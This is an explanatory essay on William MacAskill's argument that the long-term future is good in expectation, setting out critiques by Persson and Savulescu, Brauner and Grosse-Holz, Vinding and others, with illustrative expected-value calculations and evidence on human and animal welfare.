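# MacAskill's asymmetry argument that the long-term future is good in expectation

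## The argument in What We Owe the Future

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be among the main moral concerns of people alive today. In Chapter 9, he considers whether the future will contain more good than bad if humanity survives, a question on which much of the book depends. He cautiously concludes that it will. His main reason is that people sometimes do good for its own sake but hardly anyone does evil for its own sake, so the very best futures are more likely than the very worst.

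MacAskill sees two ways to improve the long run. One can make civilisation last longer, or make it better for however long it lasts. Lengthening it is worth doing for the future's sake only if the extra time is worth having. When MacAskill discussed the book in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that he co-founded, the interviewer Rob Wiblin put the worry directly: a longtermist who thinks humanity is on course to do more harm than good might be indifferent to extinction, and would rather work on improving people's values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, draws the practical line in much the same place. Those who expect a good future have more reason to work on preventing extinction, and those who don't have more reason to work on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. (People alive at the time of a catastrophe have their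 own claim to be saved, whatever the answer.)

The claim is about expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The future can therefore be good in expectation even if most of the ways it might go are mediocre, or bad in expectation because of an unlikely but very bad outcome.

The argument requires a way to value a whole future. MacAskill argues for the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. A being with more happiness than suffering adds to the sum, and a being with more suffering than happiness subtracts from it. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the journal *Utilitas*, notes that because MacAskill is uncertain which theory of population ethics is right, he adopts a low but positive "critical level", an amount of wellbeing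 that a life must exceed before creating it counts as an improvement. A critical level this low makes almost no practical difference, and Plant treats him as holding the total view. Plant is more concerned that MacAskill defends that view in only about four pages, when many philosophers regard it as a non-starter.

The future is good in expectation if its expected value is above zero, where zero is the value of a world with no sentient life. A future could meet this standard and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that humanity may very plausibly squander almost all of the value it could achieve, and he still expected the future to be good overall. Human extinction might not leave the world at zero, since other animals would probably outlive us.

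### The steps of chapter 9

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, quote the central passages of the chapter in order to dispute them. With the page numbers they give, which are those of the Oneworld edition, the argument goes like this:

1. People sometimes produce good things simply because the things are good, but they "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad" (p. 218).
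2. Even the worst atrocities fit the pattern. The perpetrators typically did harm as a means to something else, or as a side effect of it (p. 218). Sadism looks like an exception, and MacAskill replies that part of the motive for sadistic acts might have been "to maintain power and signal status" (p. 219).
3. Eutopia, the best possible future, is therefore much more likely than anti-eutopia, the worst possible one (p. 220).
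4. On the other side, the worst possible world is much worse than the best possible world is good, because the worst experiences people can have are much worse than the best ones. MacAskill grants that this "gives grounds for pessimism" (p. 216).
5. The difference in likelihood is the bigger consideration, all told. This gives "some reason" to think that the expected value of the future is positive (p. 220).

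The reply about sadism is the weakest part of this argument. A torturer partly motivated by status may also have simply enjoyed cruelty. MacAskill can concede this because he claims only that such motives are rare.

The argument depends mostly on the step from motives to probabilities, which MacAskill supports by asking how each extreme could come about. His explanation for the best future is fairly ordinary. Humanity deals with the major risks, deliberates for a long time, works out what is good, and then builds it. The corresponding explanation for the worst future is that everyone gets together and decides to create it, which he finds very hard to imagine. He writes that realistic dystopias are usually "optimized for some other end" (p. 220). A tyrant who wants to stay in power may make millions of people miserable without trying to make them as miserable as possible.

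Persson and Savulescu accept the claim about motives and add their own reason for it. They argue that pleasure could not by itself attract people on one occasion and repel them on another, so if their responses vary, something that accompanies the pleasure must explain why. But they deny that much follows about how likely good and bad futures are. Step 3 holds if overwhelmingly good and overwhelmingly bad futures both have to be made on purpose, and they think that a hellish future could also arise by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing other aims.

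The value of the whole future is a hard question, so MacAskill simplifies it by comparing the two extremes, eutopia and anti-eutopia. He wavers a little on how strong the evidence is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called both the historical and the theoretical arguments about the future's value "pretty weak", but some minutes later he called the argument from motives very powerful.

MacAskill simplifies by comparing only the best possible future, eutopia, with the worst, anti-eutopia. Persson and Savulescu doubt that there is a best or worst possible future in the strict sense, since one can always conceive of something better or worse. They suggest instead comparing the futures people would arrive at by trying equally hard to imagine an exceedingly good one and an exceedingly bad one. This answers the first objection easily, but their second is harder to answer. Eutopia could be far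 likelier than anti-eutopia while the single most probable future is bad in a less extreme way. Comparing the extremes gives no information about the futures in between, where most of the probability presumably lies.

### Three asymmetries

Writers on this subject use the word "asymmetry" for three separate claims, and MacAskill does not take the same attitude to all of them.

The motivational asymmetry is a psychological claim about what people aim at, so it bears on how likely good and bad futures are. One could accept it while holding almost any view about what makes a future good.

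Another asymmetry concerns how intense the best and the worst can be. The claim is that the worst is further below zero in value than the best is above it. Persson and Savulescu illustrate this with medieval torture, which nobody would volunteer to undergo in return for the greatest pleasure. MacAskill also accepts this asymmetry, although it counts against his conclusion. Philosophers who give suffering extra moral weight would place the worst even further below zero.

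The Asymmetry (capitalized) is a thesis in population ethics that Jan Narveson first discussed in 1967 and Jeff McMahan named in 1981. It holds that the misery a life would contain is a strong reason not to create that life, whereas the happiness it would contain is at most a weak reason to create it. MacAskill rejects this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked listeners to imagine creating someone who would live for ten years in the most extreme suffering. Clearly, one ought not to do this. He then asked why the same reasoning should not support creating someone for whom every day would be as good as your best day.

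MacAskill's argument in chapter 9 depends on the claim that happy lives add value to the world. If they add nothing, a eutopia full of new people is worth roughly zero, and any chance of a future with miserable people makes the expected value negative. The rarity of malice would reduce the expected loss but not turn it into a gain.

### A two-outcome example

Steps 3 and 4 pull in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how they trade off. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let eutopia have a probability of 10% and a value of +1. Let anti-eutopia have a probability of 0.5% and a value of −k, where k is the badness ratio: the number of times worse anti-eutopia is than eutopia is good. Count every other future as zero for the moment. Then

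expected value = (0.10 × 1) − (0.005 × k)

| Badness ratio k | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.095 |
| 10 | +0.05 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.10 |

Eutopia is 20 times as likely as anti-eutopia in this example, so the sum changes sign at k = 20. In general, when only these two outcomes count, the future is good in expectation exactly when eutopia is more than k times as likely as anti-eutopia.

For the future to be good in expectation, the factor by which eutopia is more likely than anti-eutopia must therefore be larger than the factor by which anti-eutopia is worse than eutopia is good. MacAskill says that eutopia is "much" more likely and anti-eutopia "much" worse, but he gives no number for either. He may be right that the difference in likelihood is large enough, but the asymmetry of motives cannot establish this alone, because it does not limit how much worse anti-eutopia could be.

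The result also depends heavily on the very small probability assigned to anti-eutopia. If that probability were 1% instead of 0.5%, the break-even point would fall from 20 to 10. Any estimate about the far future has a margin of error well above half a percentage point.

The most artificial part of the example is setting the value of the middle futures to zero, because they hold 89.5% of the probability. With k = 10, the expected value was +0.05. If the middle futures had an average value of −0.06 instead, they would subtract about 0.054 and leave a slight loss. If they averaged +0.06, the total would roughly double.

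### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Why might the future be good?*, posted on the blog Rational Altruist nine years before the book, Christiano (2013) compared two stories about how the future might turn out well. In the first, self-interested people bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the second, altruists use whatever influence they have to make the world good. Christiano thought the second mattered more.

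Christiano also argues that natural selection need not weed out altruism, because an agent with any long-range goal has reason to survive and gather resources. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people must compete for it as hard as somebody who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Selection has favoured selfish drives so far, he argues, because animals do not plan far ahead and parents cannot pass on their values intact. Without those two limits, it would favour patience. Patient investors end up with more of the money, and people who care what government looks like in 100 years use their political influence to shape it. Preferences about the long run would slowly come to dominate, and he expected these to be fairly benign in most people. By his own standards, a mixture of everyone's preferences might be 10 times worse than his own, but probably not 1,000 times.

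The rest of Christiano's case concerns efficiency, and he described it as mostly hand-waving. He holds that a world with twice as many happy people is about twice as good. Self-interest gives people little reason to create large happy populations, or to make sure that later generations are capable of enjoying their lives. He suspected that altruistic preferences would produce most of the value in the world even if altruists controlled only 1% of its resources. He therefore concluded that the goodness of a world depends mainly on how much explicit optimisation goes into making it good.

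Crawford objects that altruists are not the only people who care about the long run. Fanatics do too. He models the competition with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group's values spread, and f̄ is the average rate. A group grows whenever it spreads faster than average. Suppose 1% of the population starts with benign long-term values, everyone else cares only about the near term, and the benign group spreads at a rate 50% higher per year. The benign group reaches 10% within 5 years and 60% within 10. Now add a fanatical group that starts at 0.2% and spreads 20% faster than the benign one. The benign group climbs to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatical group keeps growing.

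Crawford chose those rates, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. He concludes that the future is deeply uncertain, which seems about as much as the model can support. His model still challenges step 3, though indirectly. Crawford's fanatics include Nazis and Maoists, who had a vision of how the world ought to be and so fit MacAskill's account of motives quite well. Their success would make eutopia less likely even if nobody aimed at anti-eutopia.

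In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the idea in a more general form. They compare what future agents will want for the world with what we would want after ideal reflection, with better information and as much time as we needed. The two sets of preferences are parallel if future agents agree with us exactly, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we disvalue, and orthogonal if each side is indifferent to what the other values.

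Exact opposition is improbable because it is so specific. An agent could care about a vast range of things, and one whose values had drifted at random would most likely pursue something that seems pointless to us. To oppose us exactly, it would have to identify everything we care about and want the opposite. As a rough analogy, two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

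But in this analogy, random directions are as likely to be nearly opposed as nearly parallel, so the size of the space gives no reason to expect agreement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that moral reflection makes agreement more likely. Future agents who care about getting morality right will probably be more rational than we are, know more, and have more philosophy to draw on, so their conclusions should in expectation be closer to our own reflected views than to the opposite of them. This is a substantial assumption. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that human moral intuitions might not converge, and that agents quite unlike humans might end up in control. They also acknowledge that sadistic and vengeful preferences exist today, but judge that most of what people want for others is positive, which they say is hard to quantify.

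Even if anti-parallel preferences are very rare, the future need not be good. An agent with orthogonal preferences does not want to hurt anyone, but it may do great harm to beings whose welfare it does not care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore distinguish powerful agents, who can look after themselves, from powerless beings, such as farmed animals or digital minds created as tools. The powerless beings could be far more numerous. If powerful agents are indifferent to them, their welfare depends on the side effects of those agents' actions and on their own default level of welfare, which may well be negative for animals shaped by evolution.

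However, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that some agents may deliberately create minds for the sake of those minds' welfare. Resources used this way would probably produce far more happiness or misery per unit than the side effects of using sentient tools, and they expect many more agents to want blissful minds than tormented ones. On balance, they find that space colonisation by humanity or its descendants has positive expected value on a majority, though not an overwhelming majority, of views on which welfare is what matters. It has negative expected value on views that give relatively strong priority to avoiding disvalue. They don't answer how large the side effects will be compared with what future agents intend.

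## Evidence from human behaviour and present lives

Persson and Savulescu base their case against MacAskill on the fact that people can do great harm without wishing anyone harm. They grant him the motivational asymmetry. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that most people alive today have positive wellbeing, so a human future clearly better than the present would be better than no future. But they deny that good motives make such a future likely.

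### Harm without malice

Persson and Savulescu's main premise is that harming is easier than benefiting. Anyone who has a car and lives in a densely populated area could kill or injure many people today by driving into a crowd. Almost nobody could save as many single-handedly, except in rare situations such as being able to stop a terrorist from setting off a bomb. Persson and Savulescu attribute the difference to the way organisms and ecosystems work. Many parts have to function together, and damage to any one may destroy the whole, so it takes much more to keep such a system going than to wreck it. They think this also explains why technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no device that does a comparable amount of good.

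That last claim is debatable, since vaccines have saved a very large number of lives. But a vaccination campaign takes many people years of work, while a few people could start a nuclear war in minutes, so the comparison still favours Persson and Savulescu on ease, if not on scale.

They also argue from partiality. People care most about themselves and those close to them, so they will often do larger harm to outsiders for small benefits to their own side, either as a means or as a side effect. A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power or wealth without wanting anyone to suffer for the sake of it. Victims get angry, and their revenge may be excessive. If things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, accidents will usually be harmful too, and advanced technology spreads their effects across the world and far into the future. People who badly want something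 for their own group are also prone to wishful thinking about how much it will harm others.

These are the routes by which they think a hellish future could arise unintended. They don't think a paradise could come about so easily.

Persson and Savulescu are right that a future can be likely even if nobody aims at it, but their examples, a car driven into a crowd and a nuclear war, support a weaker conclusion. Both are cases of destruction. Dead people do not suffer, and the zero point for this argument is a world with no sentient life, so destruction mostly moves the future towards zero rather than below it. The future would fall far below zero only if a very large number of beings went on living in misery, and something would have to keep them alive. Persson and Savulescu point out that a good life requires constant effort to secure food, shelter and medicine, whereas a bad life requires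 none, but people without food or shelter tend to die fairly soon. Their argument that destruction is usually permanent, while anything good needs continual upkeep, has the same problem. It gives a reason to expect less happiness, and only indirectly a reason to expect more suffering.

They do describe one way the future could have negative value overall. A catastrophe might cause enormous suffering, and conflicts over scarce resources might then prevent a recovery good enough to make up for it. If something like that lies ahead, they think it would be better for all human life to end painlessly first.

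Slavery fits the objection more closely, because slaveholders kept their victims alive to use their labour. According to the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, around 10 to 20% of the population was enslaved in many agricultural societies, though any such estimate involves guesswork. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list slave labour, war and factory farming as cases in which the harm to the victims exceeded the benefit to the people responsible. Their examples of good side effects include the gains from trade and the vaccination of wild animals against rabies.

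### Whether human lives are worth living

Persson and Savulescu assume, without arguing for it, that most people have lives with positive wellbeing. MacAskill argues for this claim in chapter 9, using several kinds of survey. None of them is very good at locating the point where a life stops being worth living.

In the most common method, people imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and say which step they are on. About 5% of the world's population answer 0 or 1, and another 5% answer 2. The share of lives below neutral depends on which step counts as neutral, and What We Owe The Future relies on a British study with only 70 participants to determine this. Taken at face value, the study's result implies that roughly 5 to 10% of people have lives below neutral.

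MacAskill's own notes give good reasons to treat it with caution. Interviews with 10 further participants showed that some had misunderstood the question. About half of the respondents gave answers that implied no step on the ladder is below neutral, while a significant minority treated a life on step 0 as infinitely bad. People also tend to rate themselves against those around them, so a 4 in one country may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

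In a study that was still unpublished when the book came out, the psychologist Matt Killingsworth and colleagues contacted people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. The blog post *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) relays the book's account of the rest of the study. The researchers asked whether people would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for instance, would blink and find themselves drinking it. On average, the 8,500 participants chose to skip about 40% of their waking hours.

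The post's title overstates the result. An hour that someone would rather skip may be only slightly unpleasant, and a good evening could easily make up for it. According to the book, when the researchers weighed the experiences people would skip against those they would keep, about 12% of people had lives that were negative on balance.

People in this study may have skipped things out of impatience. Someone might skip a pleasant drive to a theme park because they are looking forward to the park, even though they would lose the drive and gain nothing. What We Owe The Future offers two replies. In a smaller study, people looked back over a day that had already happened, when impatience should have gone, and they skipped a similar amount. Happier people also skipped less, but if impatience were the only reason for skipping, happiness would have made little difference. The smaller study is the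 more convincing reply, since happier people could skip less even if impatience explained part of the skipping.

The book also reports a more direct survey, in which 40% of American respondents said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said the reverse, and 44% said the two were about equal. About 9% wished they had never been born. A survey in India had similar results.

Research on people's emotions the previous day is more encouraging, with 74% of respondents reporting more positive than negative feelings and 18% reporting the reverse. MacAskill gives this little weight because it counts feelings without regard to their intensity, and the happiness needed to smile once during a day is far milder than the misery needed to feel depressed.

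Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that Americans rated their happiness at 65 out of 100 on average when researchers asked them at random moments, and that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of American deaths. Neither figure is strong evidence, because a score of 65 does not show where neutral is, and people whose lives are bad may stay alive for their children or because they fear a failed attempt or hell.

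The forum post *Global life satisfaction distribution* quotes MacAskill's tentative conclusion that something like 10% of people have lives below neutral. This fits the surveys, but it does not quite settle whether total human welfare is positive. If the other 90% are all above neutral by the same amount, the total is positive as long as the 10% are, on average, less than nine times as far below neutral. That seems likely only if extreme suffering is rare or not much more intense than ordinary happiness, and the surveys do not measure intensity well enough to confirm this.

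### Farmed and wild animals

The evidence about animals is worse for MacAskill's argument. Browning and Veit (2025) complain that his book gives non-human animals only one subsection of one chapter, and his overall assessment of their lives in it is fairly pessimistic.

Factory farming is the largest case of harm that nobody seeks for its own sake. According to estimates Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave in 2018, 93% of farmed animals lived on factory farms. For every human alive there were 3 or 4 farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish, and farmers raised and killed some 80 billion fish a year. Breeding has made broiler chickens so heavy that their joints may hurt for the last two weeks of their lives. Farms often confine pigs, hens and veal calves so tightly that they can barely move for weeks. According to official records, American slaughter plants scalded about 440,000 chickens alive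 in 2019. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill infers that millions probably die this way each year worldwide.

Not everyone agrees that these lives are bad overall. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood holds that most broiler chickens have positive wellbeing. His co-author, Jayson Lusk, disagrees, and MacAskill calls Norwood's view a rare exception.

Farmers and their customers want cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect. Most people express concern for farmed animals when asked, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that indirect questioning suggests the concern may be much weaker. The industry therefore fits MacAskill's account of motives. Unlike the car and the nuclear weapon, it keeps billions of beings alive in conditions that probably make their lives worse than nothing. People put constant work and investment into this without wanting the suffering, so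 one cannot assume that suffering on this scale would require someone to want it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it more likely than not that animal farming would shrink substantially or stop, because people's moral concern has tended to widen and because plant-based or lab-grown meat may become cheaper. But they noted that meat consumption per head had been growing for more than 50 years. If cheaper substitutes end factory farming, that will be good for animals but weak evidence that altruism shapes the world.

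Wild animals are far more numerous. By the same 2018 estimates, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates for every human, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die painfully soon after birth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that too little is known about how these animals experience their lives to judge whether their average welfare is positive, but they expect the total to be negative under most views on which welfare matters.

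MacAskill's low critical level makes a practical difference for wild animals. Even if the average wild animal has a life slightly above neutral, its wellbeing probably falls short of that level, so MacAskill concludes in the notes to What We Owe The Future that the existence of most wild animals is a bad thing. People have reduced wild animal populations by destroying habitat, which counts in humanity's favour if those animals' lives are bad, because it has prevented suffering. Settling other planets could reverse the effect if the settlers took animals with them.

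### The futures in the middle

MacAskill's comparison of eutopia with anti-eutopia leaves out futures in which hardly anyone uses resources to make beings either happy or miserable. If these futures contain animals shaped by evolution, there is some reason to expect more suffering than happiness in them, rather than a rough balance. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this as one reason why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. They add that animals try to cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense to produce the same learning in less time.

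Wild-animal suffering could grow alongside human civilisation. Settlers might introduce insects and other animals to make a planet habitable, without considering the animals' welfare. Even a wealthy, peaceful and well-intentioned civilisation could spread suffering this way without anyone choosing to.

The two-outcome example shows how much this could matter. It gave eutopia a probability of 10% and anti-eutopia 0.5%, which left 89.5% for everything else. The average value of the middle futures that would exactly cancel the contribution of the two extremes is

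middle value = −(0.10 − 0.005k) / 0.895

| Badness ratio k | Value from the two extremes | Average middle value that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.095 | −0.106 |
| 10 | +0.05 | −0.056 |
| 15 | +0.025 | −0.028 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 10, the middle futures need to average only about −0.056, on a scale where eutopia is +1. They would do so if 5 of their 89.5 percentage points went to futures as bad as eutopia is good and the rest were neutral.

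A slightly positive average would help MacAskill just as much, so the sign matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate it by asking what would happen if a civilisation like ours, with its farmed and wild animals, spread through space. They weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons and got a positive total, because happy humans dominated. When they weighted by the square root of that number, suffering wild animals dominated and the total was negative.

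Taking the square root makes a large difference because it shrinks the gap between big and small brains. Imagine an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human. It counts for a millionth of a human on the first weighting and a thousandth on the second. If there are 100,000 such animals per human, together they count for 0.1 humans or for 100. Give the humans a welfare of +1 and the animals −1, each multiplied by its weight, and the total per human is +0.9 or −99. (These are not the figures in the model.)

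Nobody has a good way to choose between the two weightings. Weighting by neuron count is less reassuring than it looks, because MacAskill concedes in his notes that if one includes invertebrates and simply counts neurons, nematode worms should get all our attention. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also had low confidence in several other inputs, including the future ratio of insects to humans and the chance that people will eventually improve wild animals' lives, and changing these could flip the sign of the result again.

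### Deliberate welfare against side effects

Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a reply that does not depend on this extrapolation. They argue that resources deliberately spent on welfare produce far more of it than side effects do. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that goes on conscious experience, and only a small part of that on the best experiences, so they suggest that minds designed for welfare might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it.

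If so, middle futures may be bad but hardly change the expected value. Suppose eutopia spends all its resources on happiness, and the middle futures spend the same amount on other things. Suppose also that a unit of resources spent on happiness creates r times as much happiness as a unit spent on other things causes suffering as a side effect. The middle futures are then worth −1/r. If r is 1,000, they are worth −0.001 and reduce the expected value only from 0.05 to about 0.049. If r is 10, they are worth −0.1 and the expected value falls to roughly −0.04. The expected value is zero when r is about 18.

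A small amount of altruism could also make a middle future good. With r at 1,000, a civilisation that spent 1% of its resources on creating happy minds and ignored the side effects of the other 99% would be worth about +0.009. So Brauner and Grosse-Holz can expect a positive total without expecting most futures to be good. They think the rather good futures contain more value than the rather bad ones contain disvalue.

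The reply assumes that r is large, but everything known about welfare comes from humans and other evolved animals, and nobody has built a mind for the sake of its happiness. The reply also assumes that extra happy minds make the world better, as they do on the total view. And a technology that produced happiness efficiently could presumably produce misery efficiently too, so the reply still depends on the motivational asymmetry. In a separate calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to what we would value after reflection as to its opposite. A badness ratio of 40 would cancel that advantage, and they call the inputs wild guesses.

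The reply depends most on people with these altruistic aims controlling a meaningful share of resources. Persson and Savulescu doubt that concern for the far future will ever become a leading ideal worldwide, because people respond more to problems near them than to the needs of generations they will never meet. MacAskill admits that he took a long time to accept longtermism himself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the researcher Brian Tomasik, who observes that humane values have only mild control over the world today and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to have better tools for reaching compromises and acting on what they want.

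Present behaviour gives this assumption little support. People spend heavily on their own and their families' happiness but almost nothing on creating happy beings for those beings' own sake, and they breed tens of billions of animals a year for food. Brauner and Grosse-Holz could answer that the technology for creating happy minds does not exist yet. That is true, but their reply then depends on a forecast of what people will want to do with that technology.

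## The weight of suffering and the risk of astronomical suffering

Whether the future will be good depends not only on how much happiness and suffering it will contain, but also on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. In the two-outcome example, raising the badness ratio from 10 to 30 changes the expected value from +0.05 to −0.05, even though the probabilities stay the same.

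Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Moderate versions raise the badness ratio k but leave it finite, so eutopia could still be likely enough to make the future good in expectation. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently extreme suffering, which makes k effectively infinite. The expected value would then not be positive even if eutopia were a billion times more likely than anti-eutopia. It could be positive only if extreme suffering were certain not to occur.

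### Intensity and moral weight

Anti-eutopia might be much worse than eutopia is good because it contains more suffering than eutopia contains happiness, or because suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. The two reasons multiply:

k = (S / H) × w

Here S is the amount of suffering in anti-eutopia and H is the amount of happiness in eutopia, both measured by intensity and duration, and w is the moral weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. If S is 5 times H and w is 6, k is 30. For someone who weights suffering and happiness equally, w is 1, and k is also 30 if S is 30 times H.

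S / H depends on what minds can feel, which technology might change. People have so far experienced more intense suffering than happiness, so they may underrate how good future experiences could be. The weight w is a moral question that no discovery about brains would settle.

Separating the two requires a common scale for happiness and suffering, which nobody has. Suppose someone would rather raise a starving person's life satisfaction from 1 to 2 out of 10 than a contented person's from 9 to 10. They may give suffering extra weight, or they may think the step from 1 to 2 is bigger. This ambiguity doesn't matter if one estimates k as a whole, but it makes any separate estimate of w hard to interpret.

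### Can happiness outweigh extreme suffering?

Magnus Vinding, who wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), objected that MacAskill's book never shows that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. One could accept MacAskill's argument that creating happy people is good and still deny that their happiness makes up for the worst lives. In a vast civilisation, almost everyone might be happy while trillions of beings live in unrelenting agony.

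MacAskill replied that chapter 9 does weigh goods against bads when it compares the best and worst worlds, and that he had cut a longer discussion because it complicated the chapter without changing its conclusion. He had not discussed lexical views, on which preventing one life of suffering outweighs any number of blissful lives, and he gave a brief argument against them. On such a view, preventing even a tiny chance of a life of suffering also seems to outweigh any number of blissful lives. One would have to remove a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of a single life of suffering rather than guarantee a trillion blissful lives.

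Any plausible finite weight on suffering avoids this result. If one suffering life is as bad as 10²⁰ blissful lives are good, removing that chance is worth 10⁻¹⁶ of a blissful life, far less than a trillion blissful lives.

Vinding answered that the example mixes a question about value with a puzzle about tiny probabilities. He removed the probabilities and asked whether it is better to prevent one lifetime of the most extreme torture or to create a trillion trillion trillion trillion lives of bliss. He would prevent the torture. He sees no duty to create bliss, and thinks the number of blissful lives matters about as little as the number of artworks would if the alternative were a huge art collection.

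Vinding's version is the better test of whether happiness can outweigh agony, though people will disagree about the answer. It only partly resolves MacAskill's problem, because a lexical view still needs a rule for handling risk. But a lexicalist could ignore extremely small chances and still reject MacAskill's optimism, because in a civilisation of trillions, the chance that at least one being will suffer extreme agony is close to 100%.

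### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Anthony DiGiovanni's long 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz starts from an implication of the total view that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Repugnant Conclusion. According to the total view, a world of very happy people with no suffering is worse than one where a far larger population lives in pure agony, as long as enough other people in the second world have lives barely worth living.

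Suppose the happy world has 10 billion people at +100 each, a total of +1 trillion. The other world has 100 billion people at −100 each, a total of −10 trillion. Adding 1.2 quadrillion people at +0.01 each to the other world raises its total to +2 trillion, twice that of the happy world. If suffering has ten times the weight, enough barely good lives can still outweigh it, but the number needed to match the happy world's total rises from about 1.1 quadrillion to about 10.1 quadrillion.

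DiGiovanni finds this conclusion unacceptable and takes it as a reason to hold that some suffering cannot be compensated for. According to Vinding, MacAskill considers the conclusion the strongest objection to his favoured view.

It counts less directly against the argument of chapter 9, in which the bliss of eutopia has to outweigh the suffering. Someone could hold that great happiness can make up for agony even though mild pleasures never can. DiGiovanni replies that the problem returns in another form, because each of the compensating lives could contain intense happiness and almost as much intense suffering.

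Adopting a lexical view to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion also has implications that are hard to accept. On this view, a world in which trillions flourish and one being suffers extreme agony is worse than an empty one. Gradual comparisons raise another problem. Replacing one case of torture with a very slightly milder torture for 100,000 times as many people seems worse. Repeating this step often enough reduces the pain to a pinprick, so if every step makes things worse, some number of pinpricks is worse than the original torture. To reject that conclusion, a lexicalist has to say that at some point a barely perceptible drop in intensity outweighs a 100,000-fold increase in the number of people suffering.

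Arrhenius also proved that several principles of population ethics, each very hard to deny, cannot all be true under fairly standard assumptions. DiGiovanni rejects, roughly, the principle that sparing one person a slightly bad life should not take priority over any number of excellent lives, while defenders of the total view reject a different one. He suspects that evolution biases people against his choice, since creatures that did not find life worth its suffering would have left few descendants. He still recommends serious uncertainty between the two kinds of view.

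### MacAskill's estimate of 4 to 10

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bads like suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. This is his personal estimate, from draft work.

The average weight on suffering is above 1 because some reasonable moral views give suffering extra weight and others give it equal weight, but hardly any give it less. Someone with 70% confidence in equal weight and 30% in a weight of 20 would have an average weight of 6.7. But even 1% confidence in a lexical view makes the average infinite, so any finite estimate needs a way to stop lexical views from dominating it.

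Surveys of ordinary people offer little help in determining w, because the answers depend too much on how the question is worded. What We Owe The Future cites a 2022 study by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, whose participants were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Vinding points out that the same participants thought, on average, that a population is better than nothing only if it has at least three happy people for every unhappy one. In a pilot study with 172 people, Caviola's team asked how many happy people a new world would need to make up for 10 who suffer, and the median answer was equivalent to 100 happy people for each person who suffers.

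Also, MacAskill estimates the weight of bads relative to goods, whereas k compares two whole worlds and so depends on how much suffering and happiness they contain. The table uses his range in the two-outcome example, assuming that the weight applies to equal amounts of suffering and happiness.

| S / H | k at weight 4 | Expected value | k at weight 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +0.08 | 10 | +0.05 |
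| 2 | 8 | +0.06 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 50 | −0.15 |

The top row favours MacAskill most, but he can't easily rely on it because he accepts that the worst experiences are much more intense than the best. If S is 5 times H, even the bottom of his range only breaks even on these probabilities.

### Whether suffering is easier to produce

DiGiovanni has another argument that does not require giving suffering extra weight. Many longtermists believe that value is complex, meaning that a really good world needs freedom, knowledge, love, beauty and much else together, and is far poorer if it lacks any of them. But suffering alone can make a world very bad. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world of only intense, mindless pleasure with one of only intense physical pain. Hurka thinks the first may be good but is surely not very good, while the second is vastly worse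 than nothing.

If so, people who try to make the world good may often miss, while suffering comes about easily. This counts against Christiano's claim that the goodness of a world depends mainly on how much effort goes into making it good. MacAskill has since accepted something close to the first half of the argument. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and the researcher Fin Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of many factors. A civilisation that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only about 8% of the possible value. (In these essays, "eutopia" means a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, a slightly looser standard than the book's.)

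A narrower target makes eutopia less likely. If only a fifth of the civilisations that would otherwise have reached eutopia still do, its probability in the two-outcome example falls from 10% to 2%, and the break-even badness ratio falls from 20 to 4. The near misses would still have some value, which reduces the effect unless they also contain a lot of suffering.

The argument is much weaker if hedonism is true. Hedonists hold that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves, so value is as simple as disvalue. For them, a world of intense mindless pleasure is very good, and Hurka's contrast doesn't hold. DiGiovanni concedes that the argument is weaker under hedonism but thinks it keeps some force.

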